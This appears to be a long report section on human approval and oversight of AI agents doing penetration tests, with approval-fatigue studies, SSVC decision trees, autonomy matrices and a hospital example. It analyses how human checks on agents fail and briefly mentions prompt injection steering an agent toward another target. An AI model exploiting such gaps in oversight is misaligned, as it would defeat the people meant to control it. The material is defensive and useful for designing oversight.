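In the trial, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 suspicious emails into malicious and harmless. One group worked alone. The other saw the agent's verdict with a short reason, and knew that its "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time. Bono planted some errors, such as a malicious email that the agent called harmless, with a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw that explanation missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working alone. False alarms did less harm, since the two groups did about equally badly on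 harmless emails that the agent called malicious.

Trusting the agent also reduced false alarms. Analysts who saw its verdicts correctly passed 86% of the harmless emails it had cleared, against 65% for those working alone. In a queue of 20 emails the agent had cleared, 19 harmless and one malicious, seeing the verdicts would mean about four fewer false alarms and 0.29 more missed attacks, or roughly 14 false alarms avoided for each extra attack missed. That trade-off may be reasonable for email, but it is a bad one for exploits on a hospital server, where an unnecessary refusal wastes a few minutes and a wrong approval could force the hospital to cancel a day's appointments.

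Studies from medicine show smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice. Wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 assessments (about 7%), while correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29. Time pressure made the errors larger but not more frequent. The 7% understates how often wrong advice misleads experts, because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right.

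How well people check AI advice also seems to depend on how much they care about getting it right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A review of earlier research, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found much weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. It suggests that many participants in the other studies had no reason to check the advice properly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a military experiment in which West Point cadets were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks.

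These results give some hope that a trained tester with a reputation to protect will do better than an online volunteer. But Bono's analysts were professionals doing a familiar task, with bonuses for accuracy, and the agent's false reassurance still raised their miss rate by 29 percentage points.

### Saying yes out of habit

People can also approve requests without considering any advice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines *approval fatigue* as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

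Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Little can be concluded from this figure alone, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once per session, it replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

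Anthropic's classifier, a program that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught only six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and a tester who had to answer to the hospital would probably check more carefully. But the stakes were low throughout each session, so they do not explain why people got worse as it went on.

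Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about their real work. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The types included reading secret files and running destructive commands. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, close to the 67% among the rest. The hospital therefore can't assume that a tester who writes meticulous reports will review approvals just as carefully.

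Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Those who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without close review. The survey relied on self-reports, so the true rates could be higher.

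Reviewers' habits may also change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code written by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth. Approval of code written by humans fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. The study did not measure code quality.

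A record of past approvals is a poor guide to what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a need to keep the work moving. A tool that learns from them could create a standing rule from approvals that a tester gave only because they were tired.

### Alert fatigue in security teams

Security staff had a similar problem long before AI agents. A *security operations centre* watches an organisation's network, and its analysts investigate alerts from monitoring software. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, studied a centre where nine staff protected a supercomputing facility in Illinois. Over four years, one monitoring tool produced 115 million alerts, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. Only 0.01% were connected to successful attacks.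 Software dealt with some of the alerts automatically, but nine people could not have read the rest. Even if they had read every alert, they would have missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period, because the alerts could not reveal them.

SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes. The vendor TandemTrace sponsored that paper. Surveys by two other vendors, both of which benefit if the problem looks large, differ on how many alerts go unexamined. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) repeats a figure of 28% from Prophet Security, while Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports 63% from Vectra AI.

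More false alarms do not necessarily make people miss more attacks. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 participants, recruited partly from university security courses, each judged 50 alarms. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other. Both groups typically caught about 85% of the real attacks. But in the group with more false alarms, typically 33% of the alarms that participants escalated were real, compared with 80% in the other group, and the work took 40% longer.

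The experiment lasted about an hour, and even in the group with more false alarms, one alarm in seven was real. An agent may make hundreds of safe requests for every dangerous one. The paper cites earlier research in which people did miss more attacks when 99% of the alarms were false.

Evidence that is quick to check can save some of this effort. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre and built an AI assistant for its analysts. The assistant had read-only access and presented its evidence as an analyst would, with screenshots of the pages it consulted. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time. Banstola and colleagues argue that easy verification mattered more to adoption than accuracy alone. But the high rate of reuse could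 also come from automation bias, and it doesn't show how often analysts caught the assistant's mistakes.

### Losing the skill to judge

An approver also needs to know enough to recognise a bad request. Happe and colleagues worry that testers who rely on agents will lose this knowledge, and that beginners will never acquire it if agents take over the simple jobs they used to learn from. They cite medical studies in which practitioners who relied on AI diagnosis became less able to work without it, but give no figures. Skill loss among penetration testers is plausible, but there is little data on it so far.

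The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the first people to supervise an automated system are usually its former manual operators. They can judge the system because they used to do the work by hand. Their successors lack that experience, so supervision may work well for ten years and then deteriorate without any change in the rules.

*The Human Behind the Machine*, an article by Terra Security, which sells AI penetration tests, describes organisations that are already moving their entire security operations staff from hands-on work into analysis and oversight. These people have the experience to oversee agents well today. To preserve that experience, a testing firm could have its staff do some tests by hand each year and train beginners the same way, even though an agent would be cheaper.

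### How to spend 8.3 hours

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests during a test at the hospital. Checking each one for 30 seconds takes 8.3 hours. Checking 50 of them for ten minutes each takes the same time, but somebody or something has to choose the 50, and the other 950 go ahead with no human check.

Let *D* be the number of dangerous requests, *a* the share of them that a quick check catches, and *b* the share that a careful check catches. Let *r* be the share of dangerous requests that the filter puts among the 50. The number caught is then:

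```
quick check of all 1,000:   caught = D × a
careful check of 50:        caught = D × r × b
```

Careful checking catches more when r is greater than a/b. Suppose 10 of the requests are dangerous. A quick check catches 13.6% of them, as in Anthropic's experiment, and a careful check catches an assumed 80%.

| How the tester spends the 8.3 hours | Dangerous requests the tester sees | Dangerous requests caught, on average |
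|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 requests, 30 seconds each | 10 | 1.4 |
| 50 requests from a filter that finds 90% of the dangerous ones | 9 | 7.2 |
| 50 requests from a filter that finds 10% of them | 1 | 0.8 |
| 50 requests picked at random | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With these figures, the filter has to find only 17% of the dangerous requests to beat quick checking, because quick checks catch so few of them. If quick checks caught 60%, the filter would have to find 75%.

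Bono's trial suggests that analysts who review only what an agent flags can catch fewer attacks than analysts working alone. The analysts working alone caught 79% of the malicious emails. Bono calculated that if they reviewed only the flagged emails, they would catch 88% with a perfect filter. With a filter that found 80% of the malicious emails, they would catch 80% of that 88%, or about 70%. The drop from 79% to 70% was not statistically significant, but on these figures the filter has to find about 90% of the malicious emails to match people working alone. Even the weaker filter let analysts find about five times as many malicious emails per minute, so a manager who looked only at productivity could overlook that the filter might be letting more attacks through.

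A poor filter is also hard to notice, because nobody sees the requests it leaves out. If it fails to detect one kind of dangerous request, it will miss that kind every night. The tester can use ten of the 50 checks on requests picked at random from the rest. If the filter has left nine dangerous requests among the other 950, ten random checks have only about a 9% chance of including one. Over 20 similar nights the chance rises to about 85%, so random checks reveal a poor filter only slowly and give little protection on the first night.

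### The case against approving every step

XBOW's *Human-in-the-Loop AI Pentesting* accepts that step-by-step approval helps keep an agent in scope and lets people add knowledge of the business. But it argues that the checks make tests slower and more expensive, and that attackers who use AI do not pause for human review. It concludes that organisations that keep manual checkpoints will "struggle to keep pace". XBOW sells a product in which agents work on their own and people set limits, review results and step in only if needed.

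Steve Tidwell, who manages threats for the aerospace and defence industry, argues in *The Authority Gap* that people cannot follow reasoning at machine speed and "merely serve as a rubber stamp", which makes everyone feel safer than they are. He proposes that people check the rules that govern an agent and keep control of its most important decisions, instead of reviewing every transaction. The article appeared in *Security Management*, the magazine of the security professionals' association ASIS, and does not promote a product of his own.

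A tester doesn't need to match an attacker's speed on every command, although XBOW is right that attackers don't wait. Quick approval of 1,000 requests adds about one working day, which hardly matters in a yearly test but matters a great deal if the hospital wants a test every night, since frequent tests find new flaws sooner. The attacker's speed is also a poor standard because the tester cares whether the appointments server crashes and the attacker doesn't.

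Tidwell's argument is stronger, and the experiments on approval support much of it. But those experiments mostly involve long series of small, similar requests. They don't show that a person would be careless when deciding whether to approve the only exploit of the evening, with ten minutes to consider it and the hospital's contact on the phone.

One alternative is for a human on the loop to supervise the agent. This removes the delay, but watching is tiring too. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. EDPS gives the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show. The driver was able to stop the car but didn't do so in time. Supervision works best when the agent's mistakes develop slowly or are easy to repair, because the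 supervisor usually acts after something has started to go wrong.

People can also approve limits in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools in which a person approves a whole plan, and others in which an agent acts freely inside a closed environment and asks permission only to go outside it. People seem to take these decisions more seriously than individual requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. They probably reject some plans over taste rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests that they are at least reading them.

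Limits on an agent have to cover what it may do as well as where it may go. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked. The hospital allows the agent to access the appointments server, so it also has to limit what the agent may do there.

Terra Security agrees with XBOW that an operator who approves every step becomes a "click-through gate". Terra's product lets agents work alone within limits, but a named expert approves intrusive attacks. The two companies disagree mainly about whether a person should approve the riskiest actions one by one. Each recommends the arrangement it sells, and neither article gives accident figures. Terra also promises "No false positives" in its article, but elsewhere in it reports a false-positive rate of about 10% in some kinds of test.

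On this point, Terra's position is more convincing for live systems. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer prompts, but it still recommends that a person review an agent's actions before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. An exploit on the appointments server carries much the same risk. If the agent can scan freely within the signed limits and has to ask only about exploits, a night's work might produce five requests instead of 1,000, and reviewing them for ten minutes each would take 50 minutes. The OWASP standard's higher autonomy levels allow a similar arrangement.

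### Honest mistakes and bad intentions

Human approval depends on the approver wanting the test to go well. It helps honest operators prevent accidents, as Happe and colleagues point out, but a criminal who runs the same agent also answers its approval requests. Better prompts, longer review times and smaller queues do not help in that case, because the approver wants the harm.

Protection against that person has to come from someone else. The model's provider can refuse them as a customer, and a harness controlled by the hospital or another trusted party can require a grant signed by the hospital. The hospital can also require one of its own employees to approve exploits, so that a dishonest person at the testing firm cannot authorise them alone.

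Approval can still help when the attacker is an outsider and the operator is honest. If the attacker uses prompt injection to direct the agent against another clinic, the tester can refuse, provided that the approval request names the clinic and the tester reads it. A law requiring approval prompts in every hacking agent might prevent some accidents and some manipulation of honest testers, but legislators should not rely on it to stop criminals.

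## Checklists and decision frameworks for the person deciding

A well-meaning tester can still forget to ask an important question late at night. They may check that an exploit works without asking whether the hospital they are testing has a recent backup, or call a flaw new without looking for an earlier report. A written list of questions prevents some of these mistakes, but it can make matters worse if a language model writes all the answers and the person just signs it.

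### Three jobs

Ordinary code should answer questions that have a fixed rule, such as whether an address is on the signed list, whether the permission has expired, or which day falls 30 days after the report. Code applies the same rule every time, and hidden text on a web page cannot change that rule.

A model is more useful for tasks that involve a lot of reading, such as searching bug trackers for earlier reports, finding the cloud company's testing policy or summarising a long log in a page. It should give the tester facts, each with a source the tester can open, and keep them separate from any recommendation. If a search finds nothing, the tester needs to know where the model looked.

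A named person still weighs the decision and signs it. The hospital bears the loss if the choice is wrong, and it needs somebody it can question afterwards. This is true even though a model may be better than most testers at describing the choice between accepting an hour's outage and leaving a question about patient records unanswered.

### When help becomes delegation

An agent that gathers the facts for a decision can easily end up making the decision. MetaCPAN's *SSVC::CoordinatorPublication* is the manual page for a small free software program that takes three values and looks up the result in a table. For example, if a fix is ready, attackers are using the flaw, and a notice would add to what the public knows, the program returns "publish". The lookup itself is fine, but if an agent supplies all three values and the person sees only the result, the agent has in effect decided to publish.

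Testers can check whether they made a decision themselves by asking which answers they supplied or checked, and whether any of those answers could have changed the result. If none could, they signed off on a decision that someone or something else made.

The advice on approval screens that OWASP accepted from jorgeraad helps an auditor to spot this afterwards. It has four parts:

1. Record whether the approver actively chose an answer or clicked through a default.
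2. Log the model and the prompt that shaped what the approver saw.
3. Keep every option that the software considered, including those it removed before showing the screen.
4. For high-impact decisions, preselect nothing and make refusal as prominent as approval. For the most severe, consider making the approver type a confirmation.

The first needs only one extra field in the log. The third may reveal the most. For example, if the agent considered testing on a copy of the appointments server but the screen offered only "run" and "cancel", the approver could not choose the best option.

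People also tend to follow a suggestion once they have seen it, so on questions of judgement the tester should answer before seeing the model's answer. This takes longer, so it makes sense for a handful of decisions a night rather than for every command.

### How SSVC works

*Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization* (SSVC) is the most fully developed framework for decisions about flaws. Its main idea is that a company writing a fix, a hospital installing one and a coordinator passing on a report face different decisions about the same flaw. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created SSVC in 2019 with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which offers an online calculator on its page *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*.

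Each decision has its own tree. The user answers a few questions, called decision points, by choosing from permitted values, and a table gives the outcome for every combination. There is no arithmetic. The main decision points are these:

| Decision point | What it asks | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Are attackers using the flaw now? | None; public proof of concept; active |
| Utility | How useful is the flaw to an attacker? | Laborious; efficient; super effective |
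| Technical impact | How much control or information does an attacker gain? | Partial; total |
| Public safety impact | Could people come to harm? | Minimal; significant |
| Report public | Is a usable report already public? | Yes; no |
| Supplier contacted | Has the reporter made a good-faith attempt to reach the supplier? | Yes; no |
| Report credibility | Is the report credible? | Credible; not credible |
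| Supplier cardinality | How many suppliers are responsible for the component and its fix? | One; multiple |
| Supplier engagement | Is the supplier replying and taking part? | Active; unresponsive |
| Supplier involvement | How far has the supplier got with a fix? | Fix ready; cooperative; uncooperative or unresponsive |
| Public value added | What would a notice add to public knowledge? | Limited; ampliative (it adds to what is public); precedence (it comes first) |

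Utility combines two questions, whether an attacker can automate the attack and whether a single victim system is worth a lot ("concentrated" value) or a little ("diffuse" value). A flaw is "laborious" if the attack can't be automated and the value is diffuse, "efficient" if the attack can be automated or the value is concentrated but not both, and "super effective" if both are true.

The institute's coordination centre, CERT/CC, publishes a tree for suppliers in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation*. It has four outcomes. *Defer* means no work on a patch for now, and *scheduled* means fixing the flaw in normal maintenance. *Out-of-cycle* means taking people off other projects, and *immediate* means using everyone available. This table condenses all 36 combinations:

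| Exploitation | Minimal safety impact | Significant safety impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | Scheduled; defer if laborious with partial impact; out-of-cycle if super effective with total impact | Out-of-cycle; scheduled if laborious with partial impact |
| Public proof of concept | Scheduled if laborious, or efficient with partial impact; otherwise out-of-cycle | Immediate; out-of-cycle if laborious with partial impact |
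| Active | Out-of-cycle; immediate if super effective | Immediate |

Once attackers are using a flaw, its technical impact no longer affects the outcome. Only one combination in 36 leads to "defer", and it requires the flaw to be rated "laborious". If AI agents can automate nearly any attack, nearly every flaw would be rated at least "efficient", and a supplier who follows the tree would almost never defer a patch.

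The hospital installs patches rather than writing them, so it would use a different decision tree, which also includes how exposed its own system is. CISA has a version for organisations that must consider other people's systems as well as their own. According to The CyberWire, this version adds two factors: the flaw's effect on the organisation's mission and its effect on public well-being. The outcomes range from Track to Act, which means that leaders should give the flaw their attention and it should be fixed as soon as possible.

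### Coordinating and publishing

Coordinators such as CERT/CC receive more reports than they can handle, so CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* gives them a decision tree with three outcomes: *decline* the report, *track* it without acting, or *coordinate*, which can mean reproducing the flaw, notifying suppliers or publishing. The tree has seven decision points and 192 combinations, of which 150 lead to decline, 15 to track and 27 to coordinate.

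Two of the points act as gates. If the report is already public, or if nobody has contacted the supplier, CERT/CC declines unless the flaw affects multiple suppliers, is super effective and has a significant safety impact. For a credible, private report whose supplier has heard about it, the outcomes are:

| Suppliers | Response | Minimal safety impact | Significant safety impact |
|---|---|---|---|
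| One | Active | Decline | Track; decline if laborious |
| One | Unresponsive | Coordinate; track if laborious | Coordinate |
| Multiple | Active | Decline; coordinate if super effective | Track; coordinate if super effective |
| Multiple | Unresponsive | Coordinate | Coordinate |

The supplier's failure to reply matters more than almost any other factor, which makes sense because a coordinator has little to do when the two sides are already talking.

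In the text, CERT/CC declines any report that is not credible, but in the full table, 8 of the 96 combinations with a non-credible report lead to "coordinate" and another 10 to "track". The eight that lead to "coordinate" all involve a super effective flaw with several suppliers and a significant safety impact, so these outcomes may be meant for emergencies. A person following the text would handle such a report differently from a program following the table.

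CERT/CC's *Coordinator Publication Decision* covers whether to publish a notice. It has three decision points and 27 combinations, which reduce to three rules:

| Public value added | When to publish |
|---|---|
| Precedence | Always |
| Ampliative | If attackers are using the flaw, or if an exploit is public and the supplier is not cooperating |
| Limited | Only if attackers are using the flaw and the supplier is not cooperating |

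The tree assumes that the embargo, 45 days by default at CERT/CC, has already ended, so it does not help decide when to publish. An answer of "precedence" leads to publication whatever the other two answers are. A model that searches for earlier notices, misses one and enters "precedence" could therefore publish something that CERT/CC would not have published. A decision not to publish can be changed later, but CERT/CC points out that nobody can revoke publication.

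### One score or several decisions

Most people who use CVSS look only at its base score, which describes the flaw itself. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read a server's files, but not change them, has a base score of 7.5 under version 3.1. If the flaw is efficient and has partial technical impact, the supplier's tree treats it in several ways:

| Exploitation | CVSS base score | SSVC, minimal safety impact | SSVC, significant safety impact |
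|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public proof of concept | 7.5 | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Active | 7.5 | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |

The supplier's work differs greatly between the top-left and bottom-right cells of that table, even though the CVSS base score is the same. CVSS does have optional measures for the state of exploitation and the user's own environment, so the contrast between the table and CVSS comes partly from the habit of using only the base score.

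SSVC has weaknesses too. Thirteen of the supplier's 36 combinations of answers lead to "immediate", and SSVC doesn't help a maintainer with four such flaws choose where to start, whereas CVSS scores at least put them in order. The answers also go out of date. In its guide, CISA asks users to time-stamp the exploitation answer because it describes the present and does not predict future attacks. Time-stamping matters more now that models can turn a published fix into a working exploit.

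SSVC also leaves the hard judgement to the person who chooses its inputs. Its definition of safety covers financial and psychological harm as well as injury, so that person may have to decide whether a leak of appointments at an HIV clinic is "minimal". The answer can move a fix from normal maintenance to top priority.

### How well models fill in the answers

VulnCheck has automated three of the decision points in CISA's tree (exploitation, automation and technical impact) because existing data on flaws and attacks can supply the answers. It left out the effects on an organisation's mission and on public well-being. This division is roughly right, since those effects depend on who uses the software and what they would lose.

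Results for models on the whole task are less encouraging. In *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), Al Haddad and colleagues gave 384 real vulnerabilities to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek and asked for SSVC answers. They tried twelve ways of writing the prompt and ran more than 165,000 queries. Gemini did best on three of the four decision points, but all four models tended to overstate the risk. Only DeepSeek reached even "fair" agreement with the reference decisions, on a measure that penalises near misses less than large errors. Overstating the risk of a single flaw is safer than understating it, but if a maintainer has a hundred reports, overstated risks make the urgent ones harder to find.

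*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah et al., 2025) tested how well several families of models assign CVSS scores to more than 31,000 published vulnerabilities. The models did much better than a simple baseline at judging the effect on a system's availability, but improved less on attack complexity. They often misjudged the same vulnerabilities, so combining their answers helped only slightly. One cause of these errors was that the published descriptions were vague or left out facts needed for the score.

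These models were from 2025, and the best current ones would probably do better. Even a better model cannot recover a fact that nobody wrote down, though an agent with access to the software can find it.

Human scores are also inconsistent. In a 2024 study by Wunder and colleagues, 59 CVSS users rescored vulnerabilities they had scored in an earlier survey, and 68% of the users gave different severity ratings the second time. Some of the disagreement between models and human scores must therefore come from the human scores. A hospital that wants to know whether a model is good enough should have two testers independently score the same 50 flaws, then check whether the model disagrees with the testers more than they disagree with each other.

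Small errors can matter a great deal in a tree. If a model gets each of the seven coordination answers right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all seven right only 48% of the time. Many mistakes make no difference to the outcome, however. Take a credible, private report of an efficient flaw with minimal safety impact, whose only supplier has heard about it and not replied. The outcome is "coordinate". There are eight ways to change one answer:

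| Answer changed to | New outcome |
|---|---|
| Report already public | Decline |
| Supplier not contacted | Decline |
| Report not credible | Decline |
| Supplier active | Decline |
| Laborious | Track |
| Super effective | Coordinate |
| Multiple suppliers | Coordinate |
| Significant safety impact | Coordinate |

Ordinary code can produce this list instantly for any case. The reviewer can then spend their ten minutes checking the answers that would change the outcome, such as whether the supplier has really stayed silent, and need not check the number of suppliers.

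### Who may approve, and what the agent may do alone

A decision tree gives an outcome but doesn't name who may act on it. OWASP covers this with an *authority delegation matrix*, a table of who may approve each kind of decision. Its standard requires one even at the lowest tier. At the hospital, one row might cover running an exploit on the live booking server. The duty manager may approve it, or the head of IT if the duty manager is away, but the testing firm may never approve it alone. Tier 2 adds a record of how authority passed from one person to another.

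OWASP also has an optional template for a *human review record*, for use when somebody confirms a critical finding. *Non-normative artifacts still shape the boundary* (hinotoi-agent, 2026), a note on changes to the standard, lists its contents as the reviewer's identity and qualification, evidence of the approval, and review notes. If two reviewers use the template, an outsider can compare their records, which would not be possible if each had only noted who did the check.

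An *autonomy matrix* covers the agent's side of the arrangement. Each row describes one regular job and sets a separate level of freedom for each kind of action, since an agent that may safely read logs on its own shouldn't necessarily send emails on its own. The levels are manual (a person does the work), advisory (the agent drafts and a person acts), supervised (a person approves each action), conditional (the agent acts alone within limits) and independent (a person checks afterwards). A row for the hospital could look like this:

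| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | Nightly test of the booking site, 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. |
| Reading | Independent for public pages and version numbers; supervised for anything that may hold patient data |
| Changing | Conditional: invented patients' bookings only, at most 20 a night |
| Sending | Advisory: the agent drafts messages and the tester sends them |
| Spending | Conditional: up to $200 of computing a night |
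| Deleting | Supervised |
| Accountable person | The hospital's IT security manager, by name |
| Gate | The duty manager approves each exploit on the live server |
| Remaining risk and safeguard | An invented booking could take a real patient's slot, so the agent books only at an invented clinic |
| Review and expiry | After an outage, an attempt to leave the scope or a change of model; otherwise 31 March |

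An effect counts as a change rather than a deletion if the agent could restore the earlier state by itself, without a backup. Cancelling an invented booking is a change if the agent can make the booking again. Wiping the server's memory is a deletion even if the server restarts normally, because the contents are gone. If an exploit combines reading, changing and deleting, the strictest of their levels applies.

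The expiry date stops a temporary permission from becoming permanent through neglect. After that date, the agent needs approval for everything it used to do alone until the accountable person renews the row. An overnight test would effectively stop because nobody is awake to give approval, so that person has a good reason to renew on time.

A written matrix has no effect until somebody turns each entry into a setting in the harness. They also have to check now and then that the settings still match the matrix.

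### What surgery learned about checklists

Nobody has run a trial of checklists for people who supervise hacking agents. The best evidence on checklists comes from surgery, where two large studies reached different results.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams paused before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the room, and confirmed aloud details such as the patient's identity and the sponge count. The researchers compared 3,733 patients from before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 from after.

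Five years later, David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted surgical checklists as the province began to require public reporting of their use. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) compares about 109,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
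|---|---|---|
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, both | No, neither |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the Ontario result is compatible with a fall of up to 20% in the odds of death, but not with the fall of nearly half found in the earlier study.

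Some of the explanations concern the 2009 study, which had no comparison group over the same period, so other improvements may have contributed. Staff also knew that researchers were watching them. Deaths fell most in the four poorer hospitals. In the four richer ones, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals resembled the richer group and had less room to improve.

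Other explanations concern how Ontario introduced the lists. Hospitals reported that staff used the checklist in nearly every operation, but nobody checked whether teams stopped and talked or one nurse ticked the boxes afterwards. Lucian Leape, a specialist in patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the study that teams had probably not really used the checklist. In the eight hospitals, by contrast, local leaders had trained the staff, and the share of patients who received all six measured safety steps rose from about a third to over half.

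A stronger experiment supports Leape. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, using the departments still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Checklists probably prevent harm when teams carry out the steps, and probably achieve much less when teams are merely ordered to complete a form.

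An agent makes the Ontario problem worse, because it can fill in a form perfectly in a second. One remedy is to ask for facts instead of ticks. It is easy to answer yes to "Backup made?" without checking, but harder to answer "When did the last backup finish, and who has restored a file from it?" The time should come straight from the backup system. The other lesson from surgery is to keep the pauses few. A surgical team stops three times in an operation, and a tester could reasonably stop four times in a test.

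### One flaw, four decisions

During a night test, the agent examines the page where patients upload referral letters. An open-source library maintained by two volunteers turns each letter into a preview image. When the agent uploads a document that refers to a second file, the server replies that it can't find that file. The library may therefore open any file a document names, including one with patient records. No public list describes such a flaw.

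The first decision is whether the existing permission covers this.

| Question | Who or what answers |
|---|---|
| Are the server's name and address on the signed list today? | The harness |
| Do the cloud company's rules allow this kind of test? | The model finds the passage; the tester reads it |
| Does this server make the previews, or does another company's? | The hospital's IT staff, from the site's settings |
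| Has anything changed since the hospital signed? | The hospital's contact |

The hospital's copy of the library is part of the booking site, so the permission covers it. The permission does not cover the volunteers' website and code server, although the agent may download the public code and study it on the testing firm's machine. The manager who signed the permission remains responsible and signs again only if the scope has to change. The harness stops the test if the address is not on the list or the permission has expired, and the tester stops it if nobody knows where the previews come from.

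The second decision is whether to prove the flaw by exploiting it.

| Question | Who or what answers |
|---|---|
| Exactly which file will the exploit open? | The harness, from the request itself |
| Would a copy of the site give the same answer? | Code compares versions and settings; IT staff confirm |
| What is the worst this request could do? | The model lists the possibilities; the tester adds to them |
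| What are patients using the site for tonight? | The duty manager |

The duty manager signs the authorisation on the tester's advice and chooses a copy of the server, because a run on the live server would add risk and very little knowledge. The tester places a marker file containing an invented sentence on the copy. The agent uploads a document that names the marker file, and the invented sentence appears in the preview. The harness blocks the upload if it names any other file. If the duty manager doesn't reply, that counts as a refusal. If the copy turns out to be connected to real records, everyone stops the test.

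The tester then has to judge whether the finding is real, new and serious.

| Question | Who or what answers |
|---|---|
| Does it happen again? | Code repeats the fixed steps on a fresh copy, with an ordinary letter as a control |
| Has somebody already reported it? | The model searches; the tester opens the two closest matches |
| What is the CVSS score? | The tester chooses the values; code calculates 7.5 |
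| What could patients lose? | The hospital's contact |

The tester signs a review record containing their name and qualification, the evidence they opened, and a note: "The marker text appeared in all three runs. The control showed nothing. Older versions were not tested." The last sentence may be the most useful to the volunteers. The finding goes back to the agent as a lead if a repeat fails or the claim rests only on the model's summary. If the tester and the contact disagree about the safety impact, a second person at the hospital decides, because the answer determines whether the supplier's decision tree calls for a scheduled or an out-of-cycle fix.

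Disclosure comes last.

| Question | Who or what answers |
|---|---|
| What is the volunteers' private address for reports? | The model finds it; the tester confirms it on the project's own page |
| Is anyone already using the flaw? | The hospital searches its logs and the model searches public reports, both with the time noted |
| What does the testing contract allow the firm to say? | The tester reads the clause |
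| When may the firm publish? | Code calculates the date from the firm's policy |
| Who will answer the volunteers' questions? | A named tester who has agreed to do it |

The tester confirms the address because a fake web page could trick the agent into sending the report to a thief. The hospital is told first, so it can switch off previews. The testing firm's head of disclosure then signs and sends the report, unless the draft contains patient data or the address turns out to be a public mailing list. If there is evidence of attacks, the decision is reopened because everyone has less time.

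If the volunteers never reply, the firm can turn to CERT/CC. An attacker can automate exploitation of the flaw, but most sites that use the library hold little of value, so the flaw is rated "efficient". Because the only supplier has not responded, the decision tree leads to "coordinate" whether the safety impact is minimal or significant. If the volunteers were working on a fix, the tree would lead to "decline" or "track".

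Suppose CERT/CC can't reach them either and the 45-day embargo ends. There is no fix, no known use of the flaw, and no earlier public notice, so the publishing tree leads to "publish". The tree doesn't include a question about safety, but CERT/CC's disclosure guide warns that it may be prudent to delay publishing a flaw that could put lives in danger until fewer systems have it. A model can find both passages, but the coordinator has to choose between them. The choice may depend on whether other hospitals can switch off previews as easily as this one did.
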